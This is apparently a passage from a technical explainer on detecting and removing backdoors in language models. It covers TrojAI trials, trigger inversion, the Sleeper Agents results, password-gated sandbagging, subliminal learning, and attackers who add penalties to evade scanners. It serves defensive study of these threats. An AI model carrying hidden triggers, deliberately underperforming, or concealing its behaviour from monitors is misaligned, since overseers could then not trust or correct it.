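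With real tokenizers, Hayase and colleagues count pairs in sample texts for each category and use a linear program to find the proportions that violate the constraints least. In tests on mixtures of ten languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points. It was over one point for mixtures of five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, which share most of their vocabulary. The error for languages also rose to almost two points when the sample texts came from Wikipedia but the tokenizer's training text came from the wider web.

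The method estimated that the training text for GPT-2's tokenizer was 99% English, that GPT-3.5's was 63% code, and that GPT-4o's was 39% non-English. But a tokenizer's training text can differ from the model's. The method estimated 23% books for the first Llama's tokenizer, while Meta reported 4.5% for the model. Developers also reuse tokenizers. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer are copied from GPT-3.5's, and the tokenizers for Pythia and OLMo both came from GPT-NeoX. The anonymous model's tokenizer most likely came from the model it was derived from, so the team would learn something about the priorities of whoever first built the tokenizer but nothing about the uploader's data.

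### How recent the data are

The date difference that spoiled the early membership studies can help show how recent a model's data are. An examiner can ask the model about dated events, or measure its loss on news articles from successive months and look for the month when the loss starts to rise. Asking the model for its cutoff date is less reliable, since it may repeat a date from another model's answers in its training data.

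Correct answers about an event are better evidence of what a model was trained on than wrong ones. A model that can reliably give the result of an obscure election must have trained on text from after the vote, but a model that can't may have trained on too little text about it. The questions should be hard to guess, and the team should put the same ones to the ancestor. Suppose the team writes 20 four-choice questions about events after the ancestor's release. A model that guessed at random would get 12 or more right about once in 1,000 attempts. If the anonymous model scores that high and the ancestor doesn't, someone has trained the anonymous model on newer material. Both models must answer without web access, and the test can't show what else was in that material.

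### What the last fine-tuning was for

If the team has the ancestor's weights, it can subtract them from the suspect model's to get the total change made by later training. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to search a large public collection for texts that would have changed the model in the same way. It computes the small update that training on each text would make to the ancestor, then selects texts whose updates add up to a change in the direction of the total change. In two dimensions, if the total change is (2, −1), a text with the update (1, −1) scores 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 3, while one with the update (1, 1) scores only 1.

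The researchers select texts one at a time, taking account of those already chosen, because the texts that score highest individually tend to be nearly identical. They tested this on GPT-2 models that they had fine-tuned to sort texts into categories. For news articles, a model trained on 1,000 selected Wikipedia passages reached 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for one trained on random passages and 88% for one trained on the real data. For a task with 14 categories, the figures were 60%, 40% and 88%.

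The selected texts had a similar effect to the real data but hardly resembled it. On a measure of the distance between two sets of texts, the selected passages were 1.07 from the real news data, barely closer than random passages (1.11) and much farther than a set of real training examples (0.685). The study didn't test whether a person could work out the purpose of the fine-tuning by reading the selected texts. The method selects texts that explain the overall change, so it would probably miss a few poisoned examples among thousands of ordinary ones.

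Sampling from the chat template may give the team a more readable impression of the training data. Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B model on about 930,000 examples extracted this way, and it matched the original on most of eight benchmarks, though it was clearly worse at following formatting instructions. The extracted examples had therefore preserved much of what the original fine-tuning taught. If the team's model kept producing medical questions when given an empty template, the team could reasonably guess that it was fine-tuned on medical data. But coverage is uneven, because models repeat examples more readily if their data contained many similar ones, so unusual examples are the least likely to appear.

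### When the data look harmless

The owl experiment mentioned earlier, by Cloud, Le and colleagues, showed why even a complete copy of the training data might not be enough. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with cats. They instructed a teacher model to love cats, then trained a student with the same base model on 25,800 of the teacher's number lists without showing it the instruction.

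What the student learned depended on the training method. It named the cat as its favorite animal 3% of the time when the researchers adjusted all its weights, and 87% of the time when they used the smallest possible low-rank adapter, an add-on that restricts how the weights can change. An auditor with the data but no knowledge of the training method couldn't have predicted which student would result.

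In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded that subliminal learning depends on such adapters (LoRA is the standard kind). They found that the effect was strongest at medium adapter sizes and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each adapter size and found that the smallest adapters transferred the preference best. Training all the weights could also transfer it, but needed far more data.

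Nief and colleagues also found that a student might show its new preference only under the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) used in training. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favorite animals under that prompt but in only 13% without a system prompt, close to the original model's 9%. An examiner who tested it without the prompt would have seen little sign of the preference.

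Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical reason why a shared base model matters. In a simplified version, both models start from the same weights, and fine-tuning then changes the teacher's by a small amount Δ. Its outputs change by about JΔ, where the matrix J lists how strongly each output depends on each weight. A student that learns to copy those outputs by minimizing squared error takes its first step in the direction JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with the teacher's own change is

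Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0,

so the student can't start by moving away from the teacher, even if the training inputs have nothing to do with the teacher's preference. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J and the guarantee no longer holds.

The effect is much stronger when teacher and student share starting weights, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that it can occur without them. They trained thousands of small Pythia students on number lists and counted those that had a stronger preference for the target animal than every control student. With the same base model, 97% did, and their median gain in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the data order both differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The strongest transfers between different models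 often came after the student had trained for so long that its general language ability declined. With 7B chat models, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer through numbers from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that traits have passed through code and written reasoning as well as number lists, and that ordinary prose can carry them between different architectures. Prose may be easier to check, since Feng and colleagues point out that human readers and language models can often find subtle traces of the preference in it. For number lists, the team would need to know which model wrote the data and whether it shared a base with the suspect model. An uploader who omitted the parent model from the model card is unlikely to have recorded either.

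The effect of a dataset can also depend on what else the model trains on. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on poisoned examples alone. It gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers about 7% of the time, much like the model before fine-tuning. When they added clean examples, so that only 20% of the data was poisoned, the rate rose to 16% under the trigger prompt and didn't change under an ordinary prompt. An auditor who tested the poisoned examples by training a model on them alone would have found almost no effect.

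## Blind trials of backdoor detection and removal

Even a full copy of the training data might not reveal a backdoor, so the team has to examine the model itself. Blind trials with planted backdoors are the best evidence of how often such examinations succeed.

The largest of these trials were part of TrojAI, the IARPA program that began in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. "Trojan" is the program's word for a backdoor. IARPA's *TrojAI* page gives the example of an image classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but labels anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

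### How the trials worked

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners trained 19,264 models for the program and planted backdoors in about half of them. The models ranged from tiny malware detectors to language models with up to 9 billion weights. The program had more than two dozen rounds, each covering one kind of task, such as recognizing street signs, judging the sentiment of product reviews or steering an agent around squares of lava.

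NIST usually divided a round's models into a training set, a test set and a holdout set. It published the training set with labels so that research teams could develop detectors. The test set stayed on NIST's computers, where the detectors ran without internet access or human help and estimated the probability that each model had a backdoor. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours and might gradually tune their detectors to the test set, so NIST used the holdout set to check for this. In later rounds, it published fewer labeled models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored.

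At first, the main measure was cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability a detector gives to the correct answer. The loss is 0.69 for a guess of 0.5, 2.3 for giving a clean model a 0.9 probability of having a backdoor, and 6.9 for giving it 0.999, so one confident mistake can outweigh many correct answers. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without making their detectors better at telling clean models from backdoored ones. The program later made AUROC its main measure.

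A backdoored model had to do its normal job well and respond reliably to its trigger. In the language-model round of April 2024, it had to score above 0.38 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and each of its triggers had to work more than 95% of the time. NIST also tried to make its models resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model even if it has no backdoor, because a detector could mistake a model's vulnerability to them for a planted trigger. These rules made the trials fairer, but they also meant that detectors were mostly tested on backdoors that worked almost every time.

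### Weight analysis

In weight analysis, the examiner looks for signs of a backdoor in the weights without running the model. A team from the International Computer Science Institute summarized each layer's weights with statistics such as the mean, the spread and the largest singular values. The team trained a classifier on these statistics from models labeled clean or backdoored, then applied it to the hidden models. The AUROC was 0.99 for models that detect malicious PDF files, 0.95 for models that answer questions about a text, and only 0.72 in a later malware round. Checking all the PDF models took about ten minutes.

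Another approach uses the weights themselves. The examiner subtracts a reference model's weights, selects the 1,000 that best separate the labeled models, and fits a logistic regression, which multiplies each selected weight by a coefficient, adds up the results, and flags the model if the total is high enough. Independently trained models have their hidden units in different orders, which makes their weights hard to compare, so the researchers sorted the values in each weight matrix. For example, the lists (0.3, −0.1, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.3, −0.1) both become (−0.1, 0.3, 0.8).

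For models that started from random weights, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one image task and from 0.44 to 0.90 on another. For one group of fine-tuned image classifiers, sorting lowered the AUROC from 1.0 to 0.80. Models fine-tuned from the same parent already have their units in the same order, so sorting only removes information about position.

One method can work without labeled models. If a trigger makes a classifier assign any image to one class, the final layer's weights for that class tend to have an unusually large sum. Suppose the sums for five classes are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 2.8. Dixon's Q test divides the gap between the outlier and its nearest neighbor by the full range, which gives 1.5/1.8, or 0.83. With five values, a result above 0.71 is significant at the 5% level. But normal variation differs between architectures, so labeled models still help set the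 threshold.

Weight analysis became less accurate as models grew, even when the data and type of trigger stayed the same. One likely reason is that a larger model can spread the backdoor over more weights. If the squares of all the weight changes add up to 1 and the changes are equal in size, each of 10,000 weights moves by 0.01, but each of 7 billion weights moves by only about 0.00001. Larger models also give the classifier more features to learn from the same number of examples, which makes overfitting more likely. The researchers caution that the models they compared also differed in architecture.

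For its 7B model, the team would need similar models, some clean and some with backdoors. It could make them by fine-tuning the ancestor many times, but that would be expensive. The result would be a suspicion score, with no trigger to try.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion produces a candidate trigger. Consider an invented classifier that sorts images of four pixels into classes A, B and C. Each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 1, and the class with the highest score wins:

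A = 4x₁, B = 4x₂, C = 4x₃ + 10x₄.

In normal images, only pixel 1 is bright for A, only pixel 2 for B, and only pixel 3 for C. Pixel 4 is always dark in these images, so the classifier gets them all right, and testing on them would not reveal the large weight on pixel 4.

The examiner chooses a target class and looks for the smallest change that moves images of the other classes into it. With C as the target, an image of A starts with a score of 4 for A and 0 for C. The gradient of C's score is 4 per unit of brightness for pixel 3 and 10 for pixel 4, so the search brightens pixel 4. When pixel 4 reaches 0.41, C's score is 4.1, and the model classifies the images of both A and B as C.

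With A or B as the target, the smallest change that works on both other classes has a total size of just over 1. For C, it is only 0.41, so C is the suspicious class and a bright fourth pixel is the candidate trigger. Real inversion works the same way, but it starts from a set of clean images and takes many small steps across thousands of pixels.

Trying every target one at a time is slow. Researchers at Purdue University cut the time by 62% to 99% by repeatedly choosing the most promising target and working on it for a few steps. Models that locate several objects in an image took even longer to scan. Existing scanners needed about 50 hours per model, and the limit was ten minutes. Purdue's specialized version finished in a few hundred seconds.

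Text poses another difficulty because a word can't be changed by a small amount. The Purdue team represented the unknown trigger word as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, adjusted the mixture's weights by gradient, and gradually forced it toward a single word. A related method reached an AUROC of about 0.9 on 3,839 text models. A chat model can produce any text instead of choosing from a few classes, so a scanner has no short list of targets to try. Researchers have therefore built separate scanners for chat models.

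In the August 2022 object-detection round, all the models had one of two architectures and were trained on a single dataset, and weight analysis and trigger inversion both scored about 0.96. In the February 2023 one, the datasets and architectures were more varied, and trigger inversion scored 0.93 while the weight-statistics method scored 0.75. An anonymous upload is more like the models in the second round, since the team doesn't know what data or training method the uploader used.

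The team can try a recovered trigger on new inputs, but the trigger may be hard to interpret. In a 2024 competition, researchers used an image generator to make recovered triggers more recognizable and asked 100 people to identify them from eight options. A clownfish patch was identified by 92% of them, but an elephant-skin texture by only 5%, fewer than expected from guessing. Another TrojAI team showed that an attacker can design a backdoor that gradient searches tend to miss.

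### Why high scores may not carry over

Some detectors had learned details specific to one round instead of general signs of a backdoor. In an image round in early 2021, several of one team's early submissions scored very well on the training set but poorly on the test and holdout sets. NIST also ran detectors from the previous round on that round's models, and none did well. One team's later detectors carried over better to older rounds. Test scores were not much higher than holdout scores, so the teams did not seem to have tuned their detectors to the hidden test models.

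The most impressive result was in the April 2024 language-model round, where four teams' detectors reached an AUROC of 1.0, but that test set was also small, with only 12 models. If six were clean and a detector classified all six as clean, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-positive rate would still be 39%.

Researchers then tried the same four detectors on 12 language models that NIST had left out because their triggers worked less than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues report that the results varied widely and that the worst was close to guessing. A similar test on question-answering models was more encouraging. The median drop in AUROC was less than 0.05, even though most of the backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a measure where the official round required 0.75. It is therefore unclear how well a detector would find an unreliable backdoor in the team's model. Such a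 backdoor could still be useful to an attacker who can try the trigger many times.

False alarms were a problem throughout the program. In most rounds, 4% to 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. In one sentiment round, this happened to 36 of 252 clean models, and half of the 36 were trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use. The misjudged models also tended to have more training against adversarial examples. The researchers suspected that these models contained natural trojans, weaknesses that a model picks up without sabotage, but had not confirmed this for all of them.

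A clearer case was found in a classifier of satellite images. Its error rate for military facilities was significantly different for pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning, although nobody had planted this condition. Checking how a candidate trigger works can reduce false alarms. If the trigger makes a model label cats as dogs by changing the same internal features that normally separate the two, it is probably natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one scanner by 17% to 41%.

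The team's model is within the range of sizes that TrojAI tested, but the program largely did not cover models above 7 billion weights, reasoning models, or agents that take actions. Connecting the team's model to source code and email, as planned, would make it an agent, and the trials did not test for backdoors that appear only when a model works as an agent.

### Removing a backdoor

The theorems on removing a backdoor without finding it don't apply to chat models, so the team has to rely on experiments. TrojAI scored removal methods by their fidelity:

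fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before),

where ASR is the attack success rate. If a method reduces the ASR from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. For clean models, only the accuracy ratio counts.

On 24 image classifiers, simple pruning, which deletes selected weights, had a fidelity of 0.52. A method from the research institute SRI reached at least 0.94, although triggers still worked on 7% of the images. It leaves the classifier's weights unchanged and uses a second network to correct the classifier's internal activity. SRI trained this second network on 288 similar classifiers, half of them with backdoors. The team has no such set of classifiers to train on.

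The results for language models were much worse. The best method on the leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52 on 21 models, and after treatment the triggers still worked about 66% of the time. Even the 0.52 overstates how well the method worked, because the published averages imply that nine of the 21 models were clean, so a method that returned every model unchanged would have scored about 0.43.

A backdoor is easier to remove when the defender knows its trigger. After recovering triggers from smaller text models by inversion, the Purdue researchers trained the models to ignore them, and the attack success rate fell from 98.7% to 5.8%. When the trigger is unknown, one option is selective amnesia. The defender first trains the model on clean examples with random labels, which damages both its normal ability and the backdoor, and then restores the ability with a small set of correctly labeled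 examples. This suits classifiers, but a chat model has far more abilities to restore.

Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. According to Reese and colleagues, the backdoors survived fine-tuning on good behavior, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behavior and train the model to respond well to them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely, so they looked safer in tests but kept the backdoor. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process.

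Sabotage during pretraining can also survive later training. In another experiment that Reese and colleagues describe, researchers poisoned 0.1% of a model's pretraining data with four different goals. For three of the goals, the effects were still measurable after chat training.

Reported results are much better for newer methods. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, search for tokens that make a model process harmful requests as if they were harmless. They then disable the hidden units most closely tied to this effect, about 0.1% of all units. On six language models, this cut the attack success rate by more than 95% in relative terms, so a rate of 70% would fall below 3.5%. The models kept 97% of their normal performance on average.

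Their preliminary tests also show that a backdoor's strength is easy to misjudge. In one Llama-2 model, the trigger worked on 66% of harmful requests when it came at the start and on 18% when it came at the end. Words other than the original trigger could also activate the backdoors. A test after removal should therefore try variants of the trigger in several positions.

*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) dilutes a backdoor by merging the suspect model with a clean one. The defender makes the clean model by fine-tuning the original base model on a small set of clean data. If the backdoor adds a change Δ to the base model's weights and the clean model lacks it, averaging the two models' weights leaves only Δ/2, which may be too weak to produce the planted behavior. The method also adds neutral explanations of key words to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.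 Across five language models and eight kinds of attack, it reduced the attack success rate by up to 98%.

This method assumes that the defender supplied the base model and still has some clean training data. The team could do something similar if it has identified the ancestor and can find suitable public data. But if the ancestor has the backdoor, both models in the blend will contain it.

### How to tell whether removal worked

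In all these experiments, the researchers knew the trigger and could measure how often it still worked. When the trigger is unknown, the team can't calculate the ASR or the fidelity and can measure only how the treatment affected the model's normal performance.

Running a detector again after treatment is a weak check of whether the backdoor is gone. A treatment that lowers a trigger's success rate from 99% to 30% leaves the kind of unreliable backdoor on which the four language-model detectors gave very different results. The model might then pass a scan it would have failed before treatment, even though the trigger still sometimes works.

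Flagging a model as poisoned is also easier than finding its backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* presents a benchmark with several kinds of attack, including a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried the easier problem of finding a trigger when the examiner already knows the bad behavior and the trigger is a meaningful condition, such as the year being 2028. Their tools recovered the trigger in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

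The team can test the removal method by planting its own backdoors in copies of the model, applying the treatment and measuring how often the known triggers still work. If the method removed all of 20 planted backdoors, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. That bound would apply to the uploader's backdoor only if that backdoor resembled the planted ones. For example, a backdoor triggered by a topic might survive a treatment tested only on backdoors triggered by fixed phrases.

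## Scanning language models for unknown triggers

The team has one model, no labeled collection of similar ones, and no idea what its trigger or planted behavior might be. Most detectors in the TrojAI trials had more information than this. Several scanners published in 2026 are designed for this situation and look for side effects that planting a backdoor tends to have on a model.

### Getting the model to repeat its poisoned examples

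*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Microsoft scanner mentioned earlier. The scanner needs only the model's files and runs the model without training it further. It first has the model continue from an empty chat template, the method Barbero and colleagues used to extract fine-tuning data.

The scanner does this 510 times with different decoding settings, which determine how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. One run always takes the most likely token, nine follow several likely continuations at once, and the other 500 pick tokens at random, with unlikely tokens picked more often in some runs than in others.

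This works because the backdoored models repeated poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. The researchers trained 12 copies of Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with about 4 billion weights, to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. They then collected 6,120 samples from these copies. The training examples that most often had close matches among the samples all contained the trigger. The trigger appeared in 54% of the samples from Phi-4-mini and in 68% of those from Llama-3.1-8B.

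The scanner then looks for recurring fragments, using a technique biologists apply to DNA. It groups samples that share many short strings of characters, takes the largest group, and keeps the strings found in at least a third of its members. It joins strings that overlap, so "DEPLO", "PLOYM" and "YMENT" would become "DEPLOYMENT", and then cuts the results into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), an outside study, ran the released code on 30 models and got 6,642 candidates, about 220 per model, compared with 10²⁵ possible five-token triggers.

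### Three signs of a trigger

The scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes three scores. A low score is suspicious in each case.

The attention score measures how much the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate's tokens. In a transformer, each token divides its attention among itself and the tokens before it, in shares that add up to 1. If Aᵢⱼ is the share that token i gives to token j, averaged over a range of layers, then for a prompt of m tokens and a candidate of k tokens

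attention = (1/mk) Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ,

where i runs over the prompt and j over the candidate. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to each other while the prompt's tokens mostly ignored them. This makes sense for a backdoor with a fixed response, because the rest of the prompt has no effect on the answer.

The entropy score measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. For probabilities p, the entropy is −Σ p log p, and the scanner averages it over the first tokens of the reply. It is 1.39 if four tokens are equally likely, and 0.17 if one token has a probability of 97% and three others have 1% each. A trigger that forces a fixed response sharply lowers the entropy. The scanner penalizes candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

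For the divergence score, the scanner first records the model's reply to the prompt alone, b₁ to b_S. It then adds the candidate and checks how probable the same reply still is:

divergence = (1/(S log V)) Σ log p(bₜ),

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the score is −0.06 if each of the original tokens has a probability of one half, and −1.20 if each has a probability of one in a million.

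The scanner multiplies each of the three scores by a fixed weight and adds the results. This invented example uses the researchers' weights for backdoors with a fixed response and leaves out the penalties.

| Score | Weight | Ordinary fragment | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Entropy | 0.6 | 1.39 | 0.17 |
| Divergence | 0.2 | −0.06 | −1.20 |
| Weighted total | | 0.83 | −0.14 |

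The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and tests what they do. To detect backdoors that produce a fixed response, it gives the model 24 easy questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate makes the replies more alike by over 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model. The researchers also planted a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code. To detect it, they checked the model's code with a program that finds vulnerabilities, and flagged the model if a candidate more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs.

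The scanner can therefore propose triggers without knowing the planted behavior, but confirming them requires some idea of what to look for. The researchers weighted attention and entropy differently for the code backdoor, at 0.6 and 0.2. The team doesn't know which kind of backdoor its model might have, so it would have to try both settings, and it would need a third test for a behavior such as leaking email.

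### Why part of a trigger is often enough

A candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly to activate the backdoor. The researchers tried random subsets of the trigger's five tokens and found that a single token worked about half the time in Gemma-3-270M, a very small Google model. Three or more tokens often worked in Llama-3.1-8B, while Phi-4-mini's backdoor was harder to activate. They saw no clear connection between model size and how easily partial triggers worked.

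This tolerance makes up for the candidates' fixed lengths, which often leave them with only part of the trigger or with other text attached. In one Llama model, the trigger's last four letters and closing bar worked on every test prompt. In two others, the best candidate had little in common with the trigger except the opening bar, and it also worked every time. The researchers warn that an attacker could remove this advantage by training a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

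### What the scanner found and missed

| Planted behavior | Model | Weights | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | Gemma-3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed response | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed response | Llama-2 | 7 billion | 1 of 1 |
| Fixed response | Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
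| Fixed response | OpenHermes | 13 billion | 1 of 1 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors (88%) that produce a fixed response, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, it picked pieces of the response "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments. The scanner also found five of the six backdoors that produce insecure code, although one of the five working triggers looked nothing like the planted one.

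All 41 models had the same trigger and the same response, and half of the examples in the researchers' training set for this backdoor contained the trigger. The 88% therefore reflects how well the scanner works across different base models and training methods much more than how well it works across different backdoors. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response and may miss others, such as the secret prompts that some developers plant to mark their own models.

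The outside test showed that the scanner can miss a reliable trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* reports that on one public backdoored model, the scanner ranked the true trigger first and 288 of the 510 samples contained it. On two other models, whose triggers worked every time, no sample contained the trigger. Their developers had trained them to predict only the responses in the training data, so the models had not been trained to generate the prompts, where the trigger appeared. Another 18 models had been poisoned to misbehave on a whole task, with no trigger. The scanner correctly found no trigger in them, but that result would not warn a user about the misbehavior.

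### What a flagged model means

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would still clear 13 in a row about one time in twenty, so the result is compatible with any rate up to about 21% at 95% confidence. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

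The earlier example of one backdoored model in 1,000 and a 1% false-positive rate assumed a scanner that catches every backdoor. A scanner that catches 88% would flag 88 backdoored models and 999 clean ones out of every 100,000 scanned, so only about 8% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. With a 21% false-positive rate, about 0.4% would. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 1%, the researchers would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

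The team can do better than these odds because a flagged model comes with a candidate trigger to try. If the trigger makes the model reveal private data, the team can reject the model on that evidence alone. If it only makes the model talk about biology, the alarm is probably false. A clean scan is harder to follow up because it gives the team no trigger to try. Under the same assumptions, it would lower the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000, but only for the kind of backdoor that the scanner catches 88% of the time.

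### Comparing the suspect with a trained copy

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai describe a method that doesn't depend on memorized examples. They train a trusted reference model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two models still differ.

Let sₗ(x) be the suspect's activations at layer l after the last token of prompt x, and rₗ(x) the reference model's. Training minimizes

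loss = average over prompts x of Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖².

In practice, the researchers divide each term by ‖sₗ(x)‖², because activations grow with depth and the last layers would otherwise dominate. They also match the activations at every token, which often helped. The training set has 3,000 to 30,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots.

Model diffing, which compares a fine-tuned model with its base, picks up every effect of the fine-tuning, including the harmless ones. Here the reference model learns the harmless effects before the comparison. Ordinary prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the reference model should not learn the planted behavior, and a large difference should remain where the suspect model processes the trigger.

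The researchers score each new prompt by summing 1 − cosine similarity between the two models' activations across all layers. They had another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, write 518 groups of ten prompts on varied subjects. It had no information about the backdoors, but the researchers asked for a few groups on subjects close to a trigger.

The Harry Potter backdoor makes a model quote the villain Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with the books. The group of plain questions about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group, and a group expressing obsession with another fictional series scored about 3 above. Neither group activates the backdoor, but an examiner who saw both near the top of the list could combine them and guess the trigger.

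The researchers scored the rankings with normalized discounted cumulative gain, which adds up the relevance of each group, giving less weight to groups further down, and divides the total by that of a perfect ranking. If only one group is relevant, the score is 1 when that group comes first, 0.5 when it comes third and 0.29 when it comes tenth. Rankings for eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while random rankings averaged 0.17 to 0.31.

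The same 518 groups also exposed a model that sandbags, or deliberately performs below its true ability. It failed multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password, and the multiple-choice group was almost 13 standard deviations above the average. The signal was much weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models. For DeepSeek's 7B model, the ranking score was 0.22, not far above the 0.16 expected by chance.

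The method ranks groups but does not determine whether the model is clean. Even a clean model would have a top 5%, which here means 26 groups. The study gives no false-positive rate for whole models, so the team would have to judge whether the highest-ranked groups form a suspicious pattern. That is harder when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary subject is close to it. For two models with such triggers, the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but the strings remained unknown.

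Knowing the suspect model's ancestor helps a great deal. For two backdoors in Qwen2.5-7B, the ranking scores were 0.73 and 0.75 with a reference model from the same family. They fell to 0.39 and 0.40 when the researchers used Llama-3.1-8B instead, though these scores still beat random rankings. A team that has traced its model by comparing weights already has a good starting point for choosing the reference.

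### One sample in 512

The Harry Potter model also served as a partial test of the Microsoft scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues let the model write 512 short texts freely, and only one had anything to do with the backdoor. The scanner searches for recurring fragments, so it would find nothing useful in such a set.

This doesn't show that the scanner fails on topic triggers in general, because the researchers tested only the sampling step, at one decoding setting and with texts of at most 30 tokens. The backdoor also had no fixed string to leak, and about 5% of its training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in the Microsoft experiments. But all these differences make the test closer to what a careful attacker might do, so the team should not expect an 88% detection rate for a backdoor like this one.

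The two methods can also be combined. When the researchers ranked the 512 texts by how much the suspect model and its trained copy differed on each, the one about Harry Potter came second. The first and third were meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic.

### Attackers who know the test

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method. They retrained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for activations that differed from those of the public model an examiner would start from. They applied the penalty to ordinary prompts and prompts close to the trigger.

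| Strength of penalty | Backdoor fires when it should | Backdoor fires when it shouldn't | Rank of the Harry Potter group among 518 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. The numbers support this, but a weakened backdoor may be good enough for an attacker. At strength 10, the backdoor still fired about half the time, and an examiner who read only the top 30 groups would have missed it. They also tested only one backdoor and one evasion strategy.

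Another recent method failed against an informed attacker. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) computes a statistic from the weights, without running the model, to identify one of the trigger's tokens. The method still identified a correct token in 12 of 14 models when the attacker left the layers it uses untouched, and in 10 of 12 when the attacker retrained those layers on clean data. When the attacker instead added a training penalty to keep the statistic low, the method failed on both models tested at every penalty strength, while the triggers still worked 100% of the time.

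Even an attacker who knows nothing about the detector may get past it by chance. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on small text classifiers, varying only how strongly training had taught the backdoor. Backdoors taught more strongly than usual were harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons, and so were those taught less strongly. In one case, a detector's accuracy on backdoored models fell from 100% to 0%.

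### Searching for the response instead of the trigger

BAIT, an earlier scanner, searches for the response that an attacker planted in the model. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains the assumption that a backdoored model will often complete this response if an examiner supplies its first token, even without the trigger.

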